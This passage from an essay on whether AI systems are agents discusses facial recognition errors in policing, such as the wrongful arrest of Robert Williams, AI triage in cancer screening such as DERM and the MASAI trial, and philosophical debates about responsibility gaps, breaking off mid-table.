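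The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* announced replacement software that can run without significant differences between groups, and reminded investigators to check results by hand. Those checks need attention too. All three urgent recommendations from the data protection regulator's 2026 audit of the Met concerned searches of stored images, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

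### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches, worth about $3,800, from a shop in Detroit. The shop's security contractor sent the police a copy of the surveillance video, and an examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a still from it through a facial recognition search. The results included the driver's licence photograph of Robert Williams, a black man who lived in a Detroit suburb. Kashmir Hill described the investigation in the New York Times in June 2020.

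The examiner sent Williams's photograph to the Detroit police in a report with a warning in bold capitals that it was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification. Detectives should then have looked for evidence connecting Williams with the theft, for example by asking where he had been that evening. He had posted a video from his car on the way home from work. Instead they put his photograph in a line-up with five others and showed the line-up to the security contractor, who picked him out.

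The software's candidate became an identification when the contractor picked Williams's photograph as the one that looked most like the man in the video. She hadn't been in the shop during the theft and knew the thief only from the video. The search had already selected Williams because he resembled that man, so she was largely repeating the software's comparison. But her choice went into the file as an eyewitness identification would have, and the police obtained a warrant.

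In January 2020 officers arrested Williams on his front lawn as his wife and daughters watched, and held him for about thirty hours. During questioning he held the still next to his face to show that it wasn't him. Prosecutors dropped the case. In 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000, and its police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a facial recognition search alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

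The software ranked faces by similarity, and it may have done so correctly, since a stranger's photograph can look more like a blurred image of a thief than the thief's own photograph does. The detectives treated this ranking as if it established whether Williams had been in the shop, although the software had not been given that task.

### The European two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act is meant to prevent mistakes like this. It covers remote biometric identification, which is identifying people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. A deployer may not act or decide on the basis of such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them can be the person operating the system. The rule doesn't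 cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller is who she claims to be.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so the protection may be missing where a false match can do the most harm.

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed these duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act already bans police from using live identification in public places, and has done so since February 2025, except to find missing people or victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Britain, which is outside the EU, plans its own law and regulator, according to Biometric Update's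 *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

A second check helps most if the two officers make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. But facial recognition errors tend to involve people who look alike, so the second officer will often make the same mistake as the first, and the true figure could be much closer to one in five. The examiner and the contractor had both, in a sense, already picked out Williams, and neither had any evidence beyond his appearance.

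### Alerts as information

The live software finds faces, compares them, raises alerts and deletes the data of everyone who doesn't match, all on its own. It doesn't choose who goes on the watchlist or where the van parks, and it can't detain anyone. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* describes it as a real-time aid to help officers find people. On this reading, an alert is like a phone call from a member of the public who thinks they have just seen a wanted person.

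For that to be right, officers have to use the alert as they would use the call. They need time to compare the pictures, some training in comparing faces, and the freedom to do nothing. They also have to let other evidence change their minds. The Met's figures partly support this, since officers left four of the ten falsely flagged people alone. But Shaun Thompson showed officers identity documents and they still held him for about thirty minutes, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*.

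Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of the Met's early trials, in 2018 and 2019. Officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts as not credible. They tried to act on the other 26 but lost four people in the crowd, and 14 of the 22 people they stopped were the wrong person. The officers were exercising judgement, but they accepted many false alerts. The software has improved greatly since then. It is less clear whether the officers' checking has improved, and the 2026 audit found that the Met wasn't giving them refresher training on live facial recognition.

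More accurate software may make careful checking harder to keep up, because an officer who has seen two hundred correct alerts in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

If officers stopped everyone the software flagged, its alerts would in practice determine whom they stopped, rather than just inform that decision. But that wouldn't make the software an agent, just as a lender's reliance on SCHUFA's scores doesn't make the scoring program one.

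### Alerts as intervention

There is still a case for treating the software as an agent. Unlike the hospital's detector, which waits for someone to send it a scan, the software monitors a scene continuously and responds whenever a condition is met. Pettit's robot doesn't do much more than that. The robot moves its objects itself, but agents can also get things done through others. A guard dog that brings its owner downstairs by barking at a burglar has intervened, even if only the owner chases the burglar.

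On this reading, the software must meet all three of Köhler's conditions. It plausibly meets the condition on representation, since it has a state that depicts the face in front of the camera as similar to a particular photograph. It would also need a state that specifies how things are to be, such as that no wanted person walks past without an officer checking him. Finally, it would have to issue the alert in order to bring that about, so that it would do something more if the alert failed.

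The software uses the watchlist only for comparison, although the list looks like a good candidate for the goal. The police use it as the shopper uses his list in Anscombe's example. In the Corsight test, the watchlist contained actors and cadets whom nobody wanted to arrest, and the video was about four years old. The software raised alerts for these people, who had long since left, just as it would for a wanted man on the street today.

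We could fool Pettit's robot in much the same way by connecting it to a simulated room. It would go on moving simulated blocks, and we wouldn't conclude that it had never had a goal. But the robot's next move would still depend on whether the simulated block had landed in the bucket, whereas the face matcher's next output depends only on the next face. The dog keeps barking if nobody comes, but an ordinary matcher doesn't alert anyone else if the officer in the van is looking the other way.

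So an ordinary live system seems to fail the conditions about motivation and intervention, even though its alerts can have serious consequences. The police operation as a whole meets all three conditions, because its officers know whom they are looking for, want to find them, and try again if somebody gets away.

Attaching the software to something that moves wouldn't be enough to change this. If a station's ticket gates locked whenever a face matched the watchlist, the system would stop people without an officer's help, but it would do nothing different if the man jumped over the gate. A better candidate would be a system that followed him from camera to camera, called a second patrol if the first one lost him, and stopped calling once an officer had recorded the stop. It would have a goal and more than one way of reaching it, and since officers could call it off, it would have what Nyholm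 calls supervised agency. The Met has fixed 15 cameras to street furniture in Croydon, and officers can monitor them remotely, according to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*. A network like that could supply the video, but somebody would still have to write the software to track people and call patrols.

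## From finding to care in cancer diagnosis

In the police operations, an officer always came between an alert and an arrest. Some cancer services have removed the equivalent human step. In parts of England, a patient urgently referred by her doctor with a suspicious mole can leave the cancer pathway without any doctor looking at the photograph. Most hospitals use their software for much less. The table orders the main arrangements by how much can happen as a result of the software's output without a clinician's involvement.

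| Arrangement | Output | What follows without a clinician | Who can overrule the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | An outline, a score or a tag | Nothing | Everyone who reads the scan |
| Sorting | A risk score that sends the scan to one reader or two | For most scans, no second radiologist looks | The one radiologist who reads the scan |
| Second reading | A verdict that counts as one of two | A suspicious verdict sends the scan to a discussion | The radiologists in the discussion |
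| Discharging | A label such as "benign" | The patient leaves the pathway | Nobody at the time, though the patient can come back |

### Marks and tags

DEXI, a program that dermatologists at the Mayo Clinic have tested, only gives advice. It scores a skin lesion from 0 to 10 and shows which features, such as an uneven border, contributed to the score. According to HealthDay's *AI Tool Helps Doctors Spot Skin Cancer* (2026), harmless lesions scored 2.5 on average and melanomas 6.0. The senior researcher, Jenny Link, said that before the study she didn't quite know what to do with a patient's score. Her team now suggests 3.0 as a possible threshold for considering a biopsy. DEXI does not use the patient's age, medication or history of melanoma, so the dermatologist has to weigh those herself.

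The largest study of this kind of advice is PRAIM, which included about 462,000 women at 12 German sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In Germany two radiologists read every breast scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

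The software in PRAIM tagged the least suspicious 57 per cent or so of scans as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5 per cent. The radiologist first read such a scan without help. If she judged it clear, the software showed an alert and marked a region, and she had to confirm or change her judgement.

Screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number of women. These figures are adjusted because PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software, and some read the "normal" scans with it and then switched to another viewer for the difficult ones. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts and sometimes never become dangerous.

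Radiologists overruled the software fairly often. They rejected just over half of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, and the alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also sent about 8,000 of the scans tagged "normal" to a conference, and found 20 cancers among them.

### Sorting scans and acting as second reader

MASAI, a Swedish trial, gave the software's score more influence. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist, who could see the score, read each of the others. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports earlier results in which AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' reading by 44 per cent and found 29 per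 cent more cancers.

Finding more cancers isn't clearly a benefit if some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which are found between two screenings or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group, or about 82 and 93 women.

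The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI arrangement "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and they narrowly did. So the trial is good evidence that sorting scans this way doesn't cause many more missed cancers, but it doesn't establish that it prevents any. Screening found 80.5 per cent of all the cancers in the AI group, compared with 73.8 per cent in the other group, and cleared the same share of healthy women in both. These results measure the software and the radiologists working together, since a radiologist read every scan.

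When software acts as the second reader, its verdict of "suspicious" is enough to send the scan for discussion, as a radiologist's would be. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study of about 55,600 women in Stockholm, two radiologists and a program each read every scan, so the researchers could compare different pairs of readers on the same women. According to a summary by Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist and the program together found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 per cent fewer women.

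Google's system did well in a similar role, though only in simulation. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that using the system in place of the second reader, on data from five British screening services, cut reading time by 32 per cent and raised detection by 17.7 per cent. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset its threshold.

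### Discharging patients without a doctor

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, can remove the doctor for some patients. A member of staff photographs a skin lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. A fixed algorithm then labels the lesion as one of several cancers, a pre-cancer or benign. If the lesion has features of more than one type, the algorithm gives it the most serious label.

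NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service (NHS), sets out what happens next. If the label is "benign", the patient leaves the urgent pathway and gets her result with advice about when to seek help again. If it is anything else, a dermatologist reviews the pictures and decides what to do. So only the benign label takes effect without a doctor, unless the hospital adds a "second read", in which a clinician checks the benign labels too.

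DERM received a Class III CE mark, Europe's approval for the highest-risk medical devices, in February 2025, according to Skin Analytics' *Regulatory Certification*. NICE then recommended it for three years on condition that the company and hospitals collect more evidence, and left the recommendation unchanged when it reviewed the guidance in March 2026. By May 2026, 25 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, were using it (Digital Health, *Bradford Teaching Hospitals uses AI to detect skin cancer faster*, 2026). In October the NHS began introducing it at all 18 trusts in the South East of England (Stanciuc, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, 2026).

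Not everyone agrees that hospitals should use the skin cancer tool alone. In 2025, the British Association of Dermatologists recommended that a dermatologist have some input in every patient's case until there is more evidence (The Independent, *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*). Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, oppose fully automated systems in medicine because they think that only humans can be moral agents and that humans must therefore keep meaningful control.

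The evidence on accuracy is fairly good but incomplete. In one study that NICE considered, DERM caught 94 per cent of skin cancers and dermatologists looking at pictures caught 97 per cent. In another, DERM caught 96 per cent and dermatologists who saw the patients in person caught 94 per cent. Both differences could be due to chance, and neither study tested whether the methods were equivalent. The dermatologists who saw patients in person cleared 77 per cent of harmless lesions, while DERM cleared 45 per cent.

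Skin Analytics (2026) advertises that DERM correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5 per cent of the time. This figure is its *negative predictive value*, the share of lesions labelled benign that are free of cancer. It depends heavily on how rare cancer is among the patients. About 6 per cent of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so a program that labelled every lesion benign would be right about 94 per cent of the time.

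The 99.5 per cent figure can be worked out from an example of 10,000 referrals, 600 of them cancers. DERM's sensitivity was 97 per cent in the company's data from NHS hospitals, and the company's economic model used a specificity of 42 per cent. At those rates, DERM would miss 18 cancers and correctly clear 3,948 harmless lesions. Of its 3,966 benign labels, 99.5 per cent would be right, and about one in 220 patients with a benign label would have cancer.

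Missed cancers are also hard to count, because they are recorded only if somebody finds them later. Counting interval cancers in MASAI took years for a similar reason. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports a study of 8,391 patients at two hospital sites, of whom 86 per cent agreed to let the software decide. The software discharged 31 per cent of patients at one site and 25 per cent at the other. The researchers found that missed cancers were rare and that nobody had come to harm "within available follow-up".

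Discharging patients doesn't necessarily shorten waiting times, either. Skin Analytics expects the South East to save 13,500 hours of consultants' time a year. But *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (Carson, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent fall in the share of patients waiting more than 28 days for a diagnosis at 24 NHS trusts that had introduced AI triage, because some trusts improved and others got worse.

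### Eye screening, referrals and prescriptions

Software began making decisions like DERM's outside cancer care. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which looks for retinal damage from diabetes. Staff with no training in eye disease photograph the retina at an ordinary clinic. The output is an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen her again in a year, and no doctor has to interpret the pictures. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it at ten primary care sites. Among the 819 people with complete results, it flagged 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and cleared 91 per cent of those without.

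A later trial shows that much still depends on what happens after the software gives its result. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an immediate examination by the software or the usual advice to see an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed an examination, compared with 22 per cent of the second. But only 16 of the 25 people the software flagged for referral went on to see a specialist. The software did not follow up with the other nine because it was not designed to.

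Newer products follow the same pattern. DERM Zero, which Skin Analytics launched in June 2026, works with an ordinary smartphone camera. According to HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care*, it recommends either no further action or a referral through the provider's usual pathway. Someone else still has to make the referral. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets software from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, with doctors checking the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. This goes further than a recommendation, because the renewal itself entitles the patient to collect the drug.

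### When the output influences the supervisor

A second read is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but the clinician usually knows the software's result and may go along with it even when it is wrong. This tendency is called *automation bias*.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. These effects are very large, but real software should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment also compared right suggestions only with wrong ones,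 not with unaided reading.

An older British experiment by Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues (2004) did include unaided readers. Readers who used detection software caught about 21 per cent of the cancers it had failed to mark, while a separate group without the software caught about 46 per cent of them. This is the more worrying result for DERM, because a second read has to catch cancers that the software has labelled harmless.

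In a British study of 6,900 patients, the dermatologists could see the software's diagnosis before giving their own. The lead researcher, Kashini Andrew, acknowledged that this may have influenced them (Medscape's *AI Can Flag Skin Cancer With Near-Perfect Accuracy*). The software caught 189 of 190 cancers, and a dermatologist caught the other one. But if the software and the dermatologist both mistook a cancer for a harmless mole, presumably nobody did a biopsy, and that cancer isn't among the 190.

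NICE reports that second readers at two NHS trusts overturned 40 to 50 per cent of the discharges that DERM proposed. As with the insurers' reviewers, a high rate of disagreement can make supervision look more effective than it is. NICE's outside reviewers estimated that a second read raises sensitivity from 95 to about 98 per cent. At those rates, DERM alone would miss 50 of every 1,000 cancers, and second readers would catch about 30 of those, or 60 per cent. A reader who overturned 45 per cent of the discharges at random would catch about 45 per cent of the missed cancers. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different places, but it suggests that a good deal of the overturning reflects general caution rather than skill at picking out missed cancers.

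In one respect, a clinician influenced by the label clearly still supervises the software in Nyholm's sense, because she can send the patient for a biopsy whatever the label was. But this kind of supervision also requires the ability to notice a mistake despite what the agent reports, and that ability comes in degrees. The parent in Nyholm's example watches the child rake the leaves. If the parent instead stayed indoors, asked whether the child had finished and believed the answer, he could still send the child back out, but he would never have a reason to.

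Hospitals can influence the degree by deciding what the reader sees first. In PRAIM, the safety net appeared only after the radiologist had made up her mind, but the "normal" tags appeared before. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a scan tagged "normal" and 30 on one with no tag or alert. Some of that difference is sensible because the tagged scans were easier. Eisemann and colleagues accept that the tags may also work through automation bias, and suggest this could be useful if it stops radiologists from recalling healthy women.

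Ranisch and Salloch distinguish a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, from a human "on the loop", who oversees the system. When DERM discharges patients alone, any human supervising it is on the loop. Skin Analytics describes DERM as authorised to make decisions "without oversight" (*Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*). The researchers running the University of Southampton's *REAL-DERM*, a comparison of skin cancer services at up to 16 trusts, stress that "autonomous" doesn't mean there is no NHS oversight. Both descriptions can be accurate, because no clinician checks the individual label, but NICE wants hospitals to monitor DERM's performance regularly, and they can stop using it. The engineers who monitor Nyholm's cars supervise them in much the same way. Such monitoring may prevent DERM from missing more melanomas, but it can't help the first patient whose melanoma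 is missed.

### One model in two arrangements

Supervised or not, DERM is an agent only if it has a goal and acts on it. It offers an unusually clean way to test how much the acting depends on the software, because hospitals use the same fixed algorithm in both arrangements. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that a hospital new to DERM start with a second read and move to autonomous use once it is confident. It also recommends keeping the second read for patients with black or brown skin, because the studies included so few of them. (In one of the two accuracy studies above, none of the patients had black skin, and in the other, 1 per cent did.)

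When the software labels a white patient's mole and a black patient's mole benign at the same clinic, the white patient goes home, but a clinician looks at the black patient's photograph before anyone decides on her care.

In both cases the program has the same representation of a mole, in the undemanding sense of "representation", and the same goal, if it has one at all. The cases could differ only on Köhler's third condition, intervening when things are not as they should be. The label ended the white patient's urgent referral, but only gave the clinician something to consider about the black patient. If DERM met the first two conditions, it would therefore seem to be an agent when it assessed the white patient but not when it assessed the black patient, although the program had not changed.

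That sounds absurd if the agent is the algorithm, but less so if the agent is the whole arrangement, including the clinic's rule that a benign label leads to discharge. That rule applied to the white patient but not to the black patient.

Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect of a similar change in PRAIM, in which no radiologist would have read the scans tagged "normal". Screening with the software would still have found 16.7 per cent more cancers than screening without it, almost the same advantage as before, with 57 per cent less reading. The 20 women whose cancers radiologists found despite the tag would have gone undiagnosed, and nearly 1,900 others would have avoided a recall that found no cancer. Each of these women would have had the same score and tag as in the real study, and only the screening centre's use of the tag would have changed her outcome.

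The arrangement therefore determines whether an output intervenes in a patient's care. But having an effect isn't enough to make a system an agent. Suppose DERM's goal is to get patients with harmless moles out of the urgent queue. Discharging a patient achieves this, but if a clerical error leaves her in the queue, DERM doesn't discharge her again. Like the insurer's program that sends its own denial letters, it has effects but doesn't follow them up.

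### An agent with its hands tied

One might object that this makes agency depend on the wrong thing. A woman tied to a chair is still an agent. Likewise, if DERM is an agent when it discharges patients, a second read would restrain it, but it would still be an agent.

The objection is right about the woman. She still wants to get up, strains at the rope and looks for something sharp, and she will leave if somebody cuts her loose. Her goal explains what she does both in the chair and afterwards. The objection would also be right about AlphaGo Zero if someone disconnected it from the board mid-game, because the program would still search for a winning move and would play on once reconnected. So Köhler's third condition should require an ability to intervene, given the means, rather than intervention at every moment.

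But "given the means" can't cover every connection that someone might add. Wiring a thermometer to a heater in the right way makes a thermostat, but that doesn't show that the thermometer was already a thermostat that lacked the means to act. A thermostat with a broken heater is different, because it still closes its switch when the room gets cold, and it will heat the room again after a repair. "Given the means" should therefore apply only if the part that directs behaviour towards a result was there before anyone made the connection.

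We can test this with DERM by taking away its power to discharge patients and then giving it back. Suppose that after a complaint, a hospital goes back to second reads on Monday, then allows autonomous discharge again on Friday. In between, DERM labels moles exactly as it did the week before. It doesn't look for another way to get patients out of the queue, and on Friday it doesn't return to those it would have discharged on Tuesday.

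An appointments program that held referrals open would behave differently. If the hospital locked it out of one clinic's calendar for the same four days, the program would keep each referral open, try the other clinics, and book the remaining patients when the calendar came back on Friday. It would have been an agent all week, even while the lockout limited what it could do.

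## Who is responsible if the system is, or is not, an agent

If a patient dies while the appointments program is trying its third clinic, nobody will blame the program, even if it is an agent. People will ask whether the hospital, the company that wrote the software or the doctor who made the referral is responsible. Philosophers who worry about machines' agency often do so because they suspect that in some such cases none of them is responsible either.

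*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a case that seems to support this. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and thinks the tumour may be malignant. The hospital's software, which is more accurate than he is, confidently labels it benign. He has disagreed with the software several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment starts too late. Without the software, the radiologist would have trusted his own judgement.

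For comparison, suppose the policy did cover the knee operation in the claim that scored 0.83. The program had learned from old files in which staff rejected such claims because of a confusing form. A reviewer approved the denial without opening the file, and the patient couldn't afford the operation.

### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Versions of the argument differ, but the one that depends on agency goes like this:

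1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When an artificial agent causes harm by acting on its own, its agency deprives the people who made and used it of that control or foresight.
3. The artificial agent isn't responsible either, because it isn't a moral agent.
4. So nobody is responsible for the harm.
5. But somebody ought to be.

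Without the last claim, the harm would be a misfortune and not a responsibility gap. Nobody is responsible when a volcano erupts, and nobody finds that troubling. *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering* explains that AI seems different because people design, test and profit from these systems, so the harm looks much more like harm done with tools than like an eruption. Officials who use AI also have to be accountable to the public for their decisions. John Danaher adds that after a death people want to punish somebody, and may find nobody who deserves it. He calls this a "retribution gap", and a compulsory insurance scheme for victims probably wouldn't close it.

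*Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering* includes classifiers that check unemployment insurance claims or compare a face with a known terrorist's, as well as systems that diagnose cancer, because each either acts itself or contributes significantly to someone else's practical reasoning. The difference matters for the gap argument. If the detector only contributes to the radiologist's reasoning, it has no agency of its own that could deprive him of control, so something else about it would have to do that.

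Matthias's own argument doesn't fit the detector very well either. According to Lang and colleagues' summary, the argument starts from systems that keep learning while in use, which makes them hard for anyone to control or predict. The detector stopped learning before the hospital bought it.

### People and machines as collaborators

On Valentine's Day 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California, and Google admitted that it bore some responsibility. That May, a man died when his Tesla, in autopilot mode, collided with a truck that its sensors had missed. Tesla said that its customer was always in control and responsible. Nyholm thinks that each company's answer can make sense, because people can stand in different relations to a car that drives itself. He compares three cases, which Köhler later named:

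- **Adult/Child.** An adult and a child rob a bank. It was the adult's idea, but the child holds the gun and does most of the work. The adult supervises and would start giving orders if necessary.
- **Driver.** A person travels in a car that is driving itself. She supervises it, and would take over or give it new instructions if necessary.
- **Company.** A person travels in a self-driving car whose makers monitor how it performs. They regularly update it so that it drives as they think it should.

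In Adult/Child, the adult is responsible for the robbery although the child did most of the work. Nyholm thinks that, similarly, the person in the car is responsible in Driver and the makers are mainly responsible in Company.

Nyholm argues that the car acts together with these people, not on its own. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own because she chose to play, but a child who rakes leaves because a parent told her to is collaborating with the parent, who set the goal and checks the result. Somebody else gives the car its goal, such as going to the supermarket, and can stop it, so its supervised agency is collaborative. In such a collaboration, the people who start, supervise and manage the work are responsible for it. Nyholm allows that there could be a real gap in responsibility if people lost control of a robot and couldn't stop it, or if one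 appeared on a battlefield out of thin air.

To find out which people are most responsible, he suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start it, stop it or take over from it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe what it does, and who understands at least roughly how it works. He adds that ownership and people's roles matter too.

It is sensible to ask who supervised a system, who controlled it, who could check its results and who understood it best, but these may be different people. In the cancer case, the radiologist supervised the software on that scan. The hospital could have switched it off, had chosen its threshold, and was best placed to compare its labels with later biopsies. The developer understood it best. For the denied claim, the reviewer supervised the software, the insurer had the same three roles as the hospital, and the developer understood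 the software best.

Nyholm recognizes this difficulty in the case of a car whose owner decides where it goes and whose manufacturer determines how it gets there. The car collaborates with both, but the owner and manufacturer aren't clearly collaborating with each other, and he leaves open which of them is responsible for what. Hospitals that buy software are often in the same position as the car's owner. Dividing the blame for a death among a dozen people might also leave none of them with a share that matches how serious it was.

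That worry assumes that each person's responsibility shrinks when others share it. Suppose two nurses must each check a dose, and both skip the check. Each is fully responsible, even though the other was careless too. But we can say this because we know what each nurse should have done, and we can't learn from Nyholm's questions what the radiologist, the hospital and the developer should have done.

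### What acting together requires

Köhler agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in the three cases, but denies that the people and the cars are acting together. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side down a street aren't going for a walk together. Philosophers generally agree that people who do something together need a shared intention, though they disagree about what a shared intention is.

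Two well-known accounts are no use to Nyholm. Margaret Gilbert thinks that people who share an intention take on obligations to each other, and only agents with the capacities of moral agents can have obligations. John Searle thinks that each of them needs an intention of the form "we intend", which he regards as a basic biological phenomenon. Köhler therefore turns to Michael Bratman, whose account of shared intention demands less. If Anna and Ben intend to drive to the coast together, then according to Bratman:

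1. Anna intends that they drive to the coast, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both these intentions, and in a way that fits both of their more detailed plans.
3. All this is common knowledge between them.

The detailed plans needn't be identical. Anna may want to take the motorway while Ben cares only about stopping for lunch. If Ben refuses to use motorways, one of them will have to change plans before they share an intention.

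In Driver, once the passenger has given the car a destination, the car may intend to drive there, and she may intend to use it to get home. She arrives just as safely if neither intends that *they* drive home, so Driver need not satisfy Bratman's first condition, and the others depend on it. Köhler argues that cars and most other AI systems can do their jobs without satisfying these conditions, though he doesn't claim that no machine could satisfy them.

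Nyholm could reply that he means collaboration under someone's authority, as between an officer and a soldier, and that Bratman's account is about equals. Köhler answers with an extension of that account that Scott Shapiro suggested. If Anna is in charge, she must intend that Ben make her orders part of his plans and adjust his other plans to fit. Ben must intend to do this, and it must be common knowledge between them. These conditions describe how two people coordinate within a shared activity, so they add to Bratman's first condition, which Driver can still fail. Shapiro himself prefers a weaker account that only requires the participants to accept a shared plan, but a car can drive someone home without accepting any such plan.

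This is a convincing argument against anyone who accepts an account like Bratman's. Nyholm could say he was using "collaboration" more loosely, as people do when they say a shepherd and his dog work together. But then the word wouldn't explain much. The shepherd is responsible for what happens to the sheep because he sent the dog and could have called it back, and he would be equally responsible if we said he had merely used the dog.

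### Using a dog or a machine

Köhler proposes instead that people in these cases use the machine as an instrument. We already have many norms for using instruments, including ones that are minimal agents, such as the dogs customs officers use to find drugs and the cats farmers use to control mice. A trainer who sells police dogs has to train them well enough for the job, make sure handlers can control them, check the results, and tell buyers about the risks. A handler has to know those risks, keep bystanders safe, and avoid treating the dog in ways that make it more dangerous. If the dog mauls a child, we ask which of these people failed to do what they should have.

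Köhler thinks that similar norms apply to people who make and use AI, and that these norms should be stricter because people usually have more control over a program than over a dog. He applies the same idea to Adult/Child. The adult uses the child as an instrument, but this case is more complicated because the child has her own goals and her interests matter morally.

Köhler then compares a dog with a machine that works partly by chance. Suppose somebody can achieve the same result with either, and each has a 5 per cent chance of injuring an innocent bystander. Köhler sees no difference between them that matters for responsibility. Although only the dog is an agent, using either one imposes the same risk.

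Köhler says that he doesn't have space to argue for this and relies on the example, but it does seem right. If a householder protects her garden with a dog or a spring-loaded gate, the postman has the same complaint about a 5 per cent risk of injury from either. She owes the dog food and kindness, but that doesn't affect what she owes the postman. If she hired a guard and he hit the postman, the guard would be responsible too, and perhaps she would be less so, but that is because the guard is a moral agent. The claim therefore seems right for minimal agents, which are the only ones Köhler needs it to cover.

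The gap argument also includes the claim that makers and users can't foresee what AI will do. Köhler distinguishes two things this might mean. Sometimes nobody can predict the system's behaviour at all. This is harmless in a chess program, but it makes using an armed robot reckless. More often, a system is reliable but people can't rule out a bad result, as with a well-trained dog.

A cancer detector is unpredictable only in this milder way. In the earlier example, DERM would miss about 18 of 600 skin cancers. Nobody knows in advance which patients these will be, but a hospital that uses the software knows roughly how many, and it is responsible for deciding whether that number is acceptable.

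Köhler accepts that sometimes nobody will be responsible. If the risk was low, the harm wasn't too great, and everyone took proper care, he thinks we should treat the result as an accident, as we would with any other instrument. He doesn't consider this a responsibility gap, because he thinks nobody ought to be responsible in such cases.

### What this means for classifiers

Nyholm's model applies only if the system is an agent, since one can't collaborate with something that doesn't act. An automated car plausibly is one, but the frozen detector probably isn't. If it isn't, the model doesn't cover the radiologist's use of the detector, which has to come under whatever rules govern ordinary equipment. Nyholm could accept this, because he thinks only agents raise a special difficulty about responsibility.

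It would be awkward to have one theory of responsibility for agents and another for everything else. Claims software that works on each file until it is closed is plausibly an agent, while the classifier that scores the same claims is not. Nyholm would say that the insurer collaborates with the first and only uses the second. On this view, if engineers added a routine to the classifier for requesting missing documents, the insurer would go from using it to collaborating with it.

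Köhler's account implies the same responsibility whether or not the system is an agent. His paper is only about AI systems that are agents, but if a dog and a machine that impose the same risk are morally alike, it doesn't matter which a classifier resembles more. The new routine would change the insurer's duties only by changing what could go wrong and how well the staff could prevent it.

We can also reject this version of the gap argument without settling whether the detector is an agent. If it isn't an agent, it has no agency that could deprive anyone of control. If it is a minimal agent, it is like the police dog, whose decision to bite doesn't show that nobody is responsible for the injury.

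### The missed cancer and the denied claim

Köhler gives no detailed list of duties for diagnosis or insurance, but we can work some out from what he says about dogs and their trainers.

| | The missed cancer | The denied claim |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the software on patients like those it will serve, and report the cancers it tends to miss | Find out what the old files recorded, and tell the insurer that the score predicts what the staff would have decided |
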